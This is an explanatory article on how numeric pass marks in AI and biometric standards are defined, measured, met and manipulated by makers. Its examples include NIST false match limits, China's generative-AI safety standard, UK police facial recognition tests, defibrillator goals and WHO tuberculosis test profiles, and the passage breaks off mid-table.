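# How numeric performance thresholds in AI standards are set, met and gamed

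## What is a performance threshold?

A performance threshold, or pass mark, is the measured result that an AI system must reach before someone will approve, buy or certify it. Thresholds appear in laws, technical standards and purchasing contracts, and what they measure varies widely.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets one such threshold in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), its rules for how people prove who they are online. Systems that recognise a face or a fingerprint must have a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better. This means that when the software compares samples from two different people, it may wrongly accept them as the same person at most once in 10,000 comparisons. The limit applies to every demographic group and concerns only impostors who make no effort to fool the system.

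*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the Standardization Administration of China (GB/T 45654-2025), sets another threshold for chatbots, image generators and other generative AI services for the public. It requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed kinds of risk, which range from incitement to subvert state power to breaches of privacy.

The American rule allows one error in 10,000 and the Chinese rule allows one in ten. This thousandfold difference doesn't measure their relative strictness, because the rules count different mistakes on different material. The Chinese questions are designed to cover the 31 risks, which ordinary users may seldom bring up.

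A complete threshold rule has five parts: a metric, which turns results into a figure; a test set, which is the examples used for the measurement; the number itself; someone to run the test; and a consequence for failing it. Real rules often leave some of these parts open. NIST's guidelines set the metric and the number and refer to an international standard for the test procedure, but they contain no common set of faces or fingerprints. The Chinese standard is more specific. It requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions, from which the tester draws at least 1,000, and a result under 90% leads to a verdict of "non-compliant". Chinese authorities can use that verdict when they register a service. The standard also specifies what the bank must cover, but it leaves the wording of the questions to whoever builds it.

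The number people quote as a performance threshold means little without the metric and test data it refers to. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) treats choosing a metric, choosing test data and setting an acceptable level as separate decisions. Each involves a judgement about which mistakes matter, and nobody can sensibly set the acceptable level without knowing the other two choices.

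### Reading the error rates off a table

Most of the metrics in this field are calculated from one small table, filled in here with figures from a test of British police software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the test, which used a Cognitec program that searches police custody photographs for a face. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people whose picture was in a database of about 180,000 images, and 3,914 for people whose picture was not. The program gives each candidate a similarity score and, at the setting below, returns only those scoring above 0.80. The counts in the table are derived from the laboratory's rounded percentages, so they may be off by a few.

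| | Program returns a match | Program returns no match |
|---|---|---|
| Person is in the database (3,513) | 3,478 true positives | 35 false negatives |
| Person is not in the database (3,914) | 106 false positives | 3,808 true negatives |

(In the top row, a match means the right person.)

*Recall*, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of truly positive cases that the system finds, here 3,478 out of 3,513, or 99.0%. The *false positive rate* is the share of truly negative cases that it flags, here 106 out of 3,914, or 2.7%. *Specificity* is the share of truly negative cases that it correctly leaves alone, here 97.3%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 3,478 of the 3,584 searches that produced a match, or 97.0%. *Accuracy*, in the narrow statistical sense, is the share of all answers that are correct, here 98.1%.

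Precision depends on the *base rate*, the share of cases that are truly positive. Recall and the false positive rate don't, because each is calculated within one row of the table, while precision uses both. In the laboratory's test the base rate was 47%. If only one search in a hundred concerned somebody in the database, then in 10,000 searches the program would find 99 of the 100 people who were there and return 267 false matches from the other 9,900. Precision would drop to 27%, with the same program at the same setting.

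A supplier could honestly quote very different error rates for the same mistakes, depending on whether it divides them by the number of alerts or the number of faces scanned. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition cameras in 2024–25 were true, and that the false positive rate was 0.0003%. The ten false alerts were about one in 200 of all alerts. The 0.0003% only makes sense as a share of all the faces that the cameras scanned, which is about three false alerts per million faces.

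Statistical accuracy is most misleading when the thing being detected is rare. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of an app said to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Very few people in the general population have melanoma, so a program that always answered "no" could be about as accurate without finding a single case.

Biometrics has its own names for some of these rates. The false match rate is the false positive rate of a single comparison between two people, and the false non-match rate is the share of genuine comparisons that the system wrongly rejects, or one minus recall. Other rates count something larger than a single comparison. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), published by the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for secure login, uses a false accept rate that counts whole transactions, each of which may include several attempts.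 A police search is larger still, since it compares one face with the entire database. NIST's limit of 1 in 10,000 per comparison is strict for unlocking a phone but far too loose for a police search, because searching 180,000 images would produce 18 false matches on average.

### The other threshold, inside the system

The 0.80 in the police example is a decision threshold, the score above which the running system gives a positive result. It is a setting within the product, whereas a performance threshold is a condition that somebody places on the product. Biometric systems need a decision threshold because two pictures of the same face never give identical measurements, so the software has to treat some degree of difference as close enough. NIST calls this setting an "acceptance threshold", while Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use that term for a performance threshold.

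Raising the decision threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, and lowering it does the opposite. When the National Physical Laboratory raised it from 0.80 to 0.90, false positives fell to zero, but recall fell from 99.0% to 91.9%, and the program missed about 285 people instead of 35. Lowering it to 0.70 reduced the misses to about seven but produced false positives in 32.6% (nearly 1,300) of the searches for people who were not in the database. Each setting gives one pair of error rates, which engineers call an operating point.

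According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, British police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their facial recognition program returned wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher decision threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that gave a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the lost leads, and the higher threshold was dropped by the following month. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's work reports around 25,000 searches a month, so the higher threshold would have meant roughly 10,000 fewer searches with a lead every month. The two percentages don't show how many of those leads were useful.

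The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell the reporters which setting is now in use. According to the Home Office's summary, the program at its operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. On the laboratory's images, finding the right person that often took a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, which gave an average false positive rate of about 2.7% or more. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. To address gaps like this, NIST insists that every demographic group meet the limit. It considers changing the threshold from group to group unfeasible, so a single setting has to work for everybody.

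The trade-off is harsher for some systems than for others. The Home Office has bought a newer program from Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that it achieved 100% recall with no false positives for any group, across a range of settings. Idemia's scores run into the thousands and are not comparable with Cognitec's. The test showed no trade-off, although harder images might well bring it back.

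A limit on only one type of error is easy to meet, because the maker can adjust the decision threshold until the measured rate complies and let the other error rate rise. A face recogniser that rejected everybody would have a false match rate of zero. FIDO guards against this by limiting both false accepts and false rejects and by requiring the same fixed decision threshold for both measurements. NIST requires a limit on the false match rate but only recommends a false non-match rate under 5%. A chatbot that refused every question would likewise produce no risky content, which is why the Chinese standard needs its separate cap on refusals of harmless questions.

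### Compute thresholds

The best-known number in AI law is a threshold for the computation used to train a model, not for its performance. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, when its training has used more than 10^25 floating point operations (elementary calculations). That figure doesn't directly measure how well the model works or how often it errs.

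A model that crosses the compute threshold also takes on extra duties, rather than earning approval as a product does when it reaches a pass mark. Compute has a practical advantage over test scores because developers plan and allocate it in advance. A developer can therefore know before training ends that its model will cross the threshold. It must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of knowing, according to *Recital 112* in the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

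A compute threshold is convenient, but compute is only a proxy for ability, and better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. The preamble allows for this. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes the figure as an initial one, which the authorities should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks of what models can do. Those benchmarks would raise the questions about metrics and test sets that a compute figure avoids.

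### Who sets the numbers and who checks them

Legislators can write a number into law, as the EU's did for compute, but the AI Act sets no number for accuracy and requires only that high-risk systems reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". National standards bodies and government agencies such as NIST also set figures. China's 90% comes from the Standardization Administration of China and the country's market regulator. The drafting organisations included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, so some of the companies that have to pass the test helped write it. Industry associations such as FIDO set figures for their own certificates. Buyers can also set performance requirements. The Home Office chose Idemia's program partly on how the bidders' algorithms performed in its own test environment.

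The organization that sets a threshold often leaves it to another to check whether products meet it. Before FIDO started its biometric programme in 2018, corporate customers did their own checks and vendors had to prove the same performance repeatedly, according to SecureIDNews' *FIDO launches Biometric Component Certification Program to grade biometric products* (2018). Independent laboratories now test each product once for all customers. The vendor still picks the decision threshold, and at some certification levels the laboratory confirms only a looser error rate, while the vendor uses its own data to attest to the stricter one. For NIST's guidelines, a private body called the Kantara Initiative certifies online identity services against criteria it derives from NIST's text, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

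Three terms from product regulation recur in these arrangements. In a *conformity assessment*, a maker or an outside body shows that a product meets legal requirements. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that under the AI Act, most makers of high-risk systems may do this assessment themselves if they keep extensive technical documentation, while certain systems must go to a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a public authority has designated for the task. *Accreditation* is a formal finding that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do its work. FIDO, for example, accredits the laboratories that test for its certificates.

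A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that gives products following it a legal presumption of compliance. The European Commission requests it, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write it, and it takes legal effect once it is listed in the EU's Official Journal. Makers can also show compliance in other ways. A standard on accuracy and robustness for the AI Act was still in draft when Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote. They expect it to cover how to choose, measure and document metrics, but doubt that it will set acceptable levels, because uses differ too much and scientists do not agree on what the limits should be. Under *Recital 74* in the Act's preamble, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the maker should declare the expected level of performance in the instructions for use. If Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are right about the final standard,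 a company could choose its own pass mark and still be presumed compliant.

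## What does a pass mark prove when the test data are not fixed?

Suppose a purchasing contract requires a detector of illegal images to have a precision of at least 90% but names no test set. The supplier tests it on a collection in which half the images are illegal, and it passes easily. The buyer runs the same program at the same decision threshold on a day of ordinary traffic, and it fails by a wide margin. Both tests follow the contract, so nobody can say whether the product meets the 90% requirement until somebody names the test set or describes the test distribution closely enough for two testers to get similar results. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, took this view in a 2024 consultation on software that detects terrorism and child abuse material, where it tied any threshold to a specific, standardised test. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the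 related argument that a driverless car's good record on certain roads in certain weather supports a claim about those conditions, and that any wider claim needs more evidence.

### Precision and the base rate

The supplier and the buyer got different answers because precision depends on the base rate. Of all the cases a system sees, the share that are positive and that it finds is recall × base rate. The share that are negative and that it flags by mistake is false positive rate × (1 − base rate). Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

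precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a detector has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If half of 10,000 cases are positive, it makes 4,750 correct flags and 50 false ones, so its precision is 99%. If only one case in 10,000 is positive, a million cases contain 100 positives. The detector flags 95 of them and 9,999 of the 999,900 negatives, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

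| Base rate | Precision at 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.0% |
| 1 in 10 | 91.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 49.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

This detector meets the 90% precision mark when at least about 8.7% of the cases in the test set are positive. If one case in 10,000 were positive, it would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 95,000, down from 1%, to meet the same mark.

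Changing the mix of test items can reverse which of two products scores higher on plain accuracy. In an example from Ofcom, a set of 100 items contains five illegal ones. A program that catches all five but raises ten false alarms scores 90%, while a program that flags nothing scores 95%. If half the items were illegal and the error rates stayed the same, the first would score about 95% and the second 50%.

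Testers seldom use the real base rate because they would have to label too many items. If one item in 10,000 is positive, a random sample needs about three million items to include 300 positives. Ofcom expected that its own test sets might contain a higher share of illegal material than real services do. That is reasonable if the tester reports recall and the false positive rate separately, because anyone with an estimate of the real base rate can then work out the precision. A precision figure from such a test set is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what share of its items are positive. The National Crime Agency asked for explicit ratios of benign to illegal content in test sets, but Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) requires no fixed ratio.

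### Easy cases, hard cases and drift

Correcting for the base rate only works if recall and the false positive rate are the same in use as they were in the test, and often they aren't. Both are averages over easy and hard cases, so they change with the mix. A detector that finds 99% of easy positives and 50% of hard ones has a recall of 94% on a test set with nine easy positives for every hard one. If the two kinds are equally common in use, its recall falls to about 75%, even though the program and the base rate haven't changed.

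Specificity shifts in the same way, because some negatives look much more like positives than others. Ofcom calls these "near-neighbours" and gives the example of legal pornography for a detector of child abuse images. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary images and 10% of near-neighbours, its false positive rate is 0.2% when one benign image in a hundred is a near-neighbour and 2.1% when one in five is. Ofcom wanted extra near-neighbours in its test sets, which would make a detector look worse than it is on everyday traffic, but a supplier who chooses the test data could leave them out.

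The base rate and the mix of cases usually change together. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sampled 240,000 posts at random from a single day on Twitter, 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled every post, and on average 0.7% were hateful. The researchers measured the average precision of publicly available hate speech detectors, which summarises precision across all decision thresholds. It was 9.4% on these posts, compared with 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on a suite of test cases built around known difficulties.

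Part of that fall is arithmetic, since a program that scored posts at random would have an average precision equal to the base rate. The mix of cases also mattered, because offensive but non-hateful posts were far more common than hateful ones and made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring posts in each sample. Perspective, a widely used program that scores comments for toxicity, had an average precision of 42.9% on Indian posts and 9.1% on Kenyan posts from the same day. Hateful posts were about eight times as common in the Indian sample. The program would have met a pass mark of 40% for India but not for Kenya.

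*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test, separates the two effects. It contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them as evidence for claims about public events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Human reviewers accepted an image as fake only if a source documented how someone had made or altered it. The researchers ran 24 detectors on the collection. Ten were visual detectors, which score each image, and a score above 0.5 counted as a verdict of fake.

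All ten detectors did worse than on eight earlier benchmarks, with recall 21 to 70 percentage points below their own averages on those benchmarks. The visual detector with the best earlier record, which the researchers had trained as a baseline, fell from 95% to 61% in *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and specificity. It found only 23% of the fakes, though it wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the real photographs. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the proportion of fakes in the test set, so the fall must come from the kind of images.

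A lower decision threshold would not have closed the gap. Yu and colleagues also calculated the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine photograph, which doesn't depend on the threshold. That chance fell for all ten, by 7 to 45 points. The best of the 24 detectors, a general-purpose model called Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 79%. The baseline detector would therefore have met a pass mark of 90% on the older benchmarks, while no product would have met it on the new one.

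These figures don't give the detectors' true performance online either, because the collection leaves out undocumented fakes and its roughly even split between fake and real reflects how the researchers gathered it. But *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) also found a drop in performance when it used the same threshold-free measure on open-source deepfake detectors. Their scores on material that had circulated in 2024 were on average 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the academic datasets.

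Performance can also decline after deployment, even if nobody changes the system. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation, excluding any system whose developers had retrained it or changed its decision thresholds. None of the four kept the performance it had shown in validation. Calibration, the match between the risk a model predicts and how often the event happens, often worsened before the models became detectably worse at distinguishing higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. The decline was more closely associated with changes in workflow, such as missing or late data, than with changes in the patients. The study is observational and covers one organisation, so it can't establish the cause. If workflow changes are the main cause, though, even a test set that represented the patients perfectly would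 not have revealed this risk.

Developers often make a test set by setting aside a random part of the data they collected for training, which hides this kind of problem because training and test examples can come from the same devices, people and months. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026), a study whose data include 34 months of use in mines, found that such random splits overstated performance in deployment by up to 0.41 and did not show which configuration would perform best there.

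### Sampling error and the rule of three

Even if the test distribution matches real use, the result depends on which examples the tester draws. NIST's *New Report* (2026), on statistical models for AI evaluation, separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. The second figure has a wider confidence interval because it also reflects uncertainty from the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not across the population. A rule that names its test set can specify the first figure precisely, but buyers and regulators usually want the second.

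The uncertainty is easiest to calculate when a system makes no errors at all. If its true error rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. With no errors in 300 trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%.

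A tester needs about 30,000 independent comparisons between different people, with no false matches, to show with 95% confidence that a system meets NIST's limit of one false match in 10,000. One false match raises the number of comparisons needed to about 47,400, and two raise it to about 63,000.

A test of 10,000 comparisons proves much less. Even if a system makes no errors, its true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000. If passing depends only on the measured rate, a system can make one error and still pass, so one with twice the permitted false match rate passes about 41% of the time. The British police software gave no false positives in 3,914 searches at its stricter setting. By the same arithmetic, if those searches were independent, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,300.

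Biometric comparisons are often not independent, because testers use the same people in more than one comparison. Photographs of 250 people can be paired in 31,125 ways, enough for the 30,000-comparison test, but each person appears in 249 of the pairs. If the software confuses one person with many others, the errors cluster, and if that person isn't in the sample, none of those errors appear. By the rule of three, a trait that causes false matches could be present in up to 1.2% of the population and still be missing from 250 randomly chosen people. A tester would need 60,000 people to make 30,000 comparisons without using anybody twice.

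*Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (Fogliato, Patil and Perona, 2023) notes that researchers have often overlooked both this dependence and the difficulty of measuring low error rates. Methods exist for calculating a confidence interval from dependent comparisons, but its width and how reliably it contains the true rate vary with the degree of dependence. Medical test data have a similar problem when one patient contributes several images. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that dividing such data by patient may be better than dividing them by image, since the aim is to predict performance on new patients.

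### Retests and confidence bounds

Chance matters most for products close to the pass mark. Suppose a product must get at least 270 of 300 randomly drawn items right, or 90%. If its true accuracy is 88%, the binomial distribution gives it about a 16% chance of passing. If the maker can try again with fresh items each time, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 1 − 0.836^5, or about 59%. A hidden test set doesn't prevent this, because the maker doesn't have to improve the product or see the questions beforehand. A product with a true accuracy of 92% fails a single attempt about 9% of the time.

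Larger tests reduce both errors. With 1,000 items, the smallest sample that the Chinese standard for generative AI allows, the 88% product has about a 3% chance of passing on one attempt and a 13% chance of passing at least once in five. With 50 items, its chance of passing on one attempt is about 44%. If the assessor pools the results of all five 300-item tests instead of accepting the best one, the product's chance of passing falls from 59% to less than 1%.

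So far, a product has passed if its *point estimate*, the measured result, reached the pass mark. A stricter rule would require the lower confidence bound to reach the pass mark, so that a product would pass only if its test result made a true rate below 90% implausible. With 300 items and a one-sided 95% bound, the product would need at least 279 correct answers, or 93%.

| True pass rate | Chance of passing if the measured result must reach 90% | Chance of passing if the lower bound must reach 90% |
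|---|---|---|
| 88% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 55% | 5% |
| 92% | 91% | 30% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 95% |

Under the point-estimate rule, substandard products often pass, so buyers and users bear much of the risk, which quality engineers call consumer's risk. The lower-bound rule moves most of the risk to the maker, because an adequate product can easily fail. This is called producer's risk. In a 300-item test, a maker who wants to be 95% sure of passing the lower-bound rule needs a true pass rate of about 95%, well above the official 90%.

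Under the point-estimate rule, the maker of a weak product does best with a small test, whereas the lower-bound rule gives the maker of a good product a reason to pay for a large one. With 3,000 items, the score needed under this rule falls to about 91%, and a product with a true rate of 92% passes about 99% of the time. The lower-bound rule therefore seems the better default where a wrong approval could hurt people, provided makers can afford the larger test. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask how much of the range of plausible results should lie above the acceptable level, and find that the EU's AI Act leaves the choice open.

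Neither rule covers every source of uncertainty. Training the same model again can give a noticeably different result, and a confidence interval based only on test items doesn't include that variation. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* reports a configuration that passed a rule based on the average of repeated trainings, even though its 5% quantile, the level that only the worst twentieth of trainings fall below, was less than a tenth of what random guessing would achieve.

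### Subgroups

A product can pass on its average result even if it would fail on one group of people. Suppose nine-tenths of the test items come from a majority group, on which the product is right 94% of the time, and the rest come from a minority group, on which it is right 60% of the time. The overall result is 90.6%. Similarly, the British police software's average false positive rate hid a much higher rate for Black women.

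A pass mark for each group solves this in principle, but the samples quickly become too small. A random test of 300 items contains only about 30 from a group that makes up a tenth of the population. If the product's true pass rate for that group is 80%, it will still get at least 27 of the 30 right, and so reach 90%, about 12% of the time. To include about 300 items from that group, a random sample needs 3,000 items in total. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, it needs 30,000. Testers can manage with smaller samples by collecting extra examples from small groups, as long as they weight the groups by their real shares when they calculate the overall average.

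Testing more groups also gives a product more chances to fail by bad luck. Suppose a product has a true pass rate of 92% in each of ten groups, and an assessor tests each group on 300 separate items with a 90% pass mark. Each result has about a 9% chance of falling short, so the product fails in at least one group about 60% of the time. The assessor can either allow an occasional shortfall, at the risk of missing a group whose true rate is below 90%, or pay for larger samples.

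Combining characteristics further increases the number of groups. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that a test set can contain the right proportions of each sex and each ethnicity and still misrepresent Black women, because balancing every combination takes a very large dataset. A tester would need 300,000 independent comparisons without an error to show with 95% confidence that a system meets NIST's false match limit in each of ten groups. That would require 600,000 people if nobody appears twice.

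## How is the number chosen?

Statistics can show how well a test result supports a pass mark, but people have to decide where to set it. Committees and agencies have chosen pass marks by weighing the harm of each kind of error, comparing products with human experts, polling specialists, working backwards from a public health goal, grading products against each other and copying numbers from older rules. Many pass marks are based on more than one of these methods.

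### Weighing the harm of each error

An automated external defibrillator analyses a collapsed person's heart rhythm to determine whether they need an electric shock. A shock can save someone in ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that usually kills within minutes, or in some cases of ventricular tachycardia, a very fast rhythm. But it can also disrupt a heart that is beating normally. In 1997 the American Heart Association (AHA) published performance goals for the software that analyses the rhythm. A manual from Philips, a defibrillator manufacturer, lists each goal with a lower confidence limit.

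| Rhythm | Correct decision | Goal | Lower confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Shock | Sensitivity above 90% | 87% |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock | Sensitivity above 75% | 67% |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Specificity above 99% | 97% |
| Asystole (no electrical activity) | No shock | Specificity above 95% | 92% |
| Other rhythms that need no shock | No shock | Specificity above 95% | 88% |

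Krauthamer, Gomatam and Tovar (2010) explain in *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs* that the goals differ between rhythms because the risks and benefits of a shock do. *A review of progress and an advanced method for shock advice algorithms* ranks specificity above sensitivity because an unnecessary shock may cause cardiac arrest in someone who wasn't having one. A missed shockable rhythm delays treatment and lowers the chance of survival.

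That ranking is open to dispute. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018) for one family of defibrillators lists the possible harms in decreasing order of seriousness, with failure to identify a rhythm that needs a shock first and shocking a heart that has a pulse seventh. The AHA's stricter figure for normal rhythm may partly reflect what was achievable, since normal rhythm is easier to tell from fibrillation than many other abnormal rhythms are.

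In its general form, the method tries to minimise this sum:

total harm = (missed cases × harm of one miss) + (false alarms × harm of one false alarm)

The numbers of misses and false alarms depend on the base rate. Krauthamer and colleagues cite a hospital study in which 23% of adults with apparent cardiac arrest had a rhythm that needed a shock. Suppose software that only just meets the goals analyses 1,000 such patients, and all 230 who need a shock are in fibrillation. It misses 23 of them. If the other 770 have abnormal rhythms covered by the 95% goal, it wrongly shocks nearly 40. The wrong shocks outnumber the misses even though the specificity goal is stricter. However, many of the patients wrongly shocked have no working heartbeat to disrupt.

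The weak point is deciding how much weight to give each of the two harms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that a developer can multiply the penalty for one type of error by a factor representing its relative importance. For a melanoma detector, this means weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, and some ethicists deny that the two can be measured on one scale.

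The AHA's goals also apply only to clean recordings, whereas rescuers' chest compressions add electrical noise. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* reports that the defibrillators it studied met the goals overall in real emergencies, with 94.9% sensitivity and at least 99.3% specificity, but that their specificity on asystole was 86.5% during compressions. In *Deep Learning Strategy for Sliding ECG Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a neural network that analysed five seconds of signal at a time missed two of the goals when compressions filled all five seconds. It met them all once compressions had stopped for between one and two seconds.

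### Copying an existing number

Krauthamer and colleagues report that American and international standards bodies adopted the AHA's goals, and that the AHA left them unchanged when it updated its defibrillation guidelines in 2005. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal*, published in 2026, still uses the same four percentages as its pass marks and describes them as AHA requirements, although they began as recommendations.

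A copied number can also be applied to cases it was never meant for. *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of cardiac arrest in children, used the general goals "by default" because nobody had set any for children. Copying can lose details too. The review that ranks specificity above sensitivity gives the AHA's minimum values as 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, without the separate figures for normal rhythm and tachycardia.

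Committees have sensible reasons to copy a number. Copying avoids reopening an old argument and lets engineers compare a new device with those of 20 years ago. The four-fifths rule in American employment practice, which compares the rates at which employers select different groups, has lasted in much the same way. But a familiar number can look better justified than it is, because people who see it in a later document rarely check the original.

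### Matching human performance

If patients already accept a dermatologist's error rate, it seems reasonable to accept software that makes no more errors. But it is difficult to decide which dermatologist to compare the software with. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether the standard should be the average human or the best, and whether software that beats the human on one metric must also do so on the others. They cite studies that compared melanoma software with panels of 58 and 157 dermatologists, and scores vary widely within panels of that size.

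The best score in a large panel is partly luck. Suppose 50 doctors each have a true accuracy of 80% and make their errors independently. If each judges 100 images, the top scorer will typically get about 88% by chance. A rule that requires software to beat the best doctor would set a pass mark that no doctor in the panel could reliably reach.

The right comparison also depends on the software's job. In an example from Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, a hospital gives high-risk patients a yearly skin check by a dermatologist, while other people see one only if their general practitioner notices something suspicious. Software that replaced the yearly check would have to outperform dermatologists, but software that supported general practitioners could be less accurate and still improve on current care. One might also demand more of software than of a doctor because its decisions are harder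 to contest.

The value of a comparison with humans depends on the cases used. The AHA recommended that three experts agree on the identity of every test rhythm. That makes the correct answers more trustworthy, but it leaves out the rhythms on which experts disagree, which are probably the ones software would most often get wrong.

### Asking experts: the Angoff method

Without a good external standard, a committee can still make its guesses in an orderly way by using the Angoff method, which comes from professional examinations. Each judge imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates, for each question, the chance of a correct answer. If a judge's estimates for three questions are 90%, 70% and 50%, the expected score is 2.1 out of 3, or 70%. The organisers show the judges how far their figures differ and usually let them revise their estimates after discussion. The average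 of the judges' final figures becomes the pass mark.

Ten expert radiologists in the United States adapted the method to doctors who read screening mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. There were no exam questions, so the panel considered a hypothetical pool of doctors and set limits for minimum competence directly on measures of their work, including sensitivity, specificity, the share of women called back for more tests, and the number of cancers found. The panel worked in two phases and treated each measure separately. The study also estimated how the limits would affect American radiology.

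Treating the measures separately is a problem because a radiologist who calls back more women will tend to find more cancers but also raise more false alarms. In *Criteria for identifying radiologists with acceptable screening mammography interpretive performance*, six expert breast imagers updated the limits using combinations of measures. One combination paired sensitivity with specificity, for clinics that can trace all the cancers their radiologists missed.

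The Angoff method makes a judgement more consistent and easier to explain, but it can't show that the judgement is right. A different panel might choose a different number, and people who set a minimum for their own profession have reasons not to fail too many colleagues. The limits are also hard to apply to individual doctors. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* warns that results are imprecise for those who read few mammograms. If five women in every thousand have cancer, a doctor who reads 1,000 mammograms a year will see about five cases, and a single miss will lower the measured sensitivity by 20 percentage points. Software avoids this problem because a tester can run it on as many old mammograms as a hospital can supply.

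### Working back from need

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 2.6 million people who developed tuberculosis in 2023 went undetected. WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) describes the tests that would help find them. The profiles cover any technology, including software that reads chest X-rays, and their accuracy figures come from a model with three main inputs:

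- The whole screening process, including the confirmatory test, should find at least 60% of the people with tuberculosis in the group.
- At least 5% of the people who screen positive should have the disease, because researchers have evaluated the confirmatory tests on groups with about that share.
- The minimum version of a test should achieve this where 1% of people have tuberculosis, and the ideal version where 0.25% do.

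The modellers then fixed either sensitivity or specificity and calculated the other. The 5% condition is a requirement for precision, so the precision formula can be rearranged to find the highest permissible false positive rate:

false positive rate = recall × base rate × (1 − precision) / (precision × (1 − base rate))

With 90% recall (sensitivity), a 1% base rate and 5% precision, the formula gives a false positive rate of 17.3%, or a specificity of about 83%. WHO's minimum for a single, highly accurate test is 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which gives a precision of 4.3%, so WHO seems to have rounded the specificity down. For the ideal version, with 95% sensitivity, the formula gives a specificity of 95.5%, and WHO set it at 95%.

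WHO describes two other kinds of test. One is followed by a second screening test, such as a chest X-ray, so its minimum specificity is only 60%. The other is a cheap, portable test with at least 60% sensitivity and 98% specificity. A test that only just met these minimums would lead to the detection of only about 50% of cases, so WHO relaxed its target of detecting 60% for this kind of test.

The exception makes sense because a test can only find cases among the people it reaches. A test with 90% sensitivity that reaches 40% of a district can find at most 36% of its cases, while one with 60% sensitivity that reaches 80% can find up to 48%. *WHO target product profile for TB detection at peripheral settings* (Kohli, Korobitsyn and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that less accurate but more accessible diagnostic tests can find as many cases as the current standard of care, or more.

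This method gives each number a reason that outsiders can check, but people still choose the inputs, and a target of 70% instead of 60% would have produced different figures. The method can also set targets that no test can meet. In places where only 0.1% of people have tuberculosis, no hypothetical test in the model met the targets, even when combined with a second one. WHO calls its criteria "indicative rather than absolute", so a test that falls short on one of them could still be recommended if it is cheap enough or easy to use.

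### Grading against current products

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, bases its thresholds on what products already achieve. Its AILuminate safety test for chatbots covers 12 categories of hazard, and the official version uses 12,000 private prompts per language. A group of AI models judges whether each response violates the rules. MLCommons then compares the chatbot with a reference system, a composite of the two best-scoring models with freely downloadable weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters.

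| Grade | Share of responses that violate the rules |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference system's share |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times, up to 3 times |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times |
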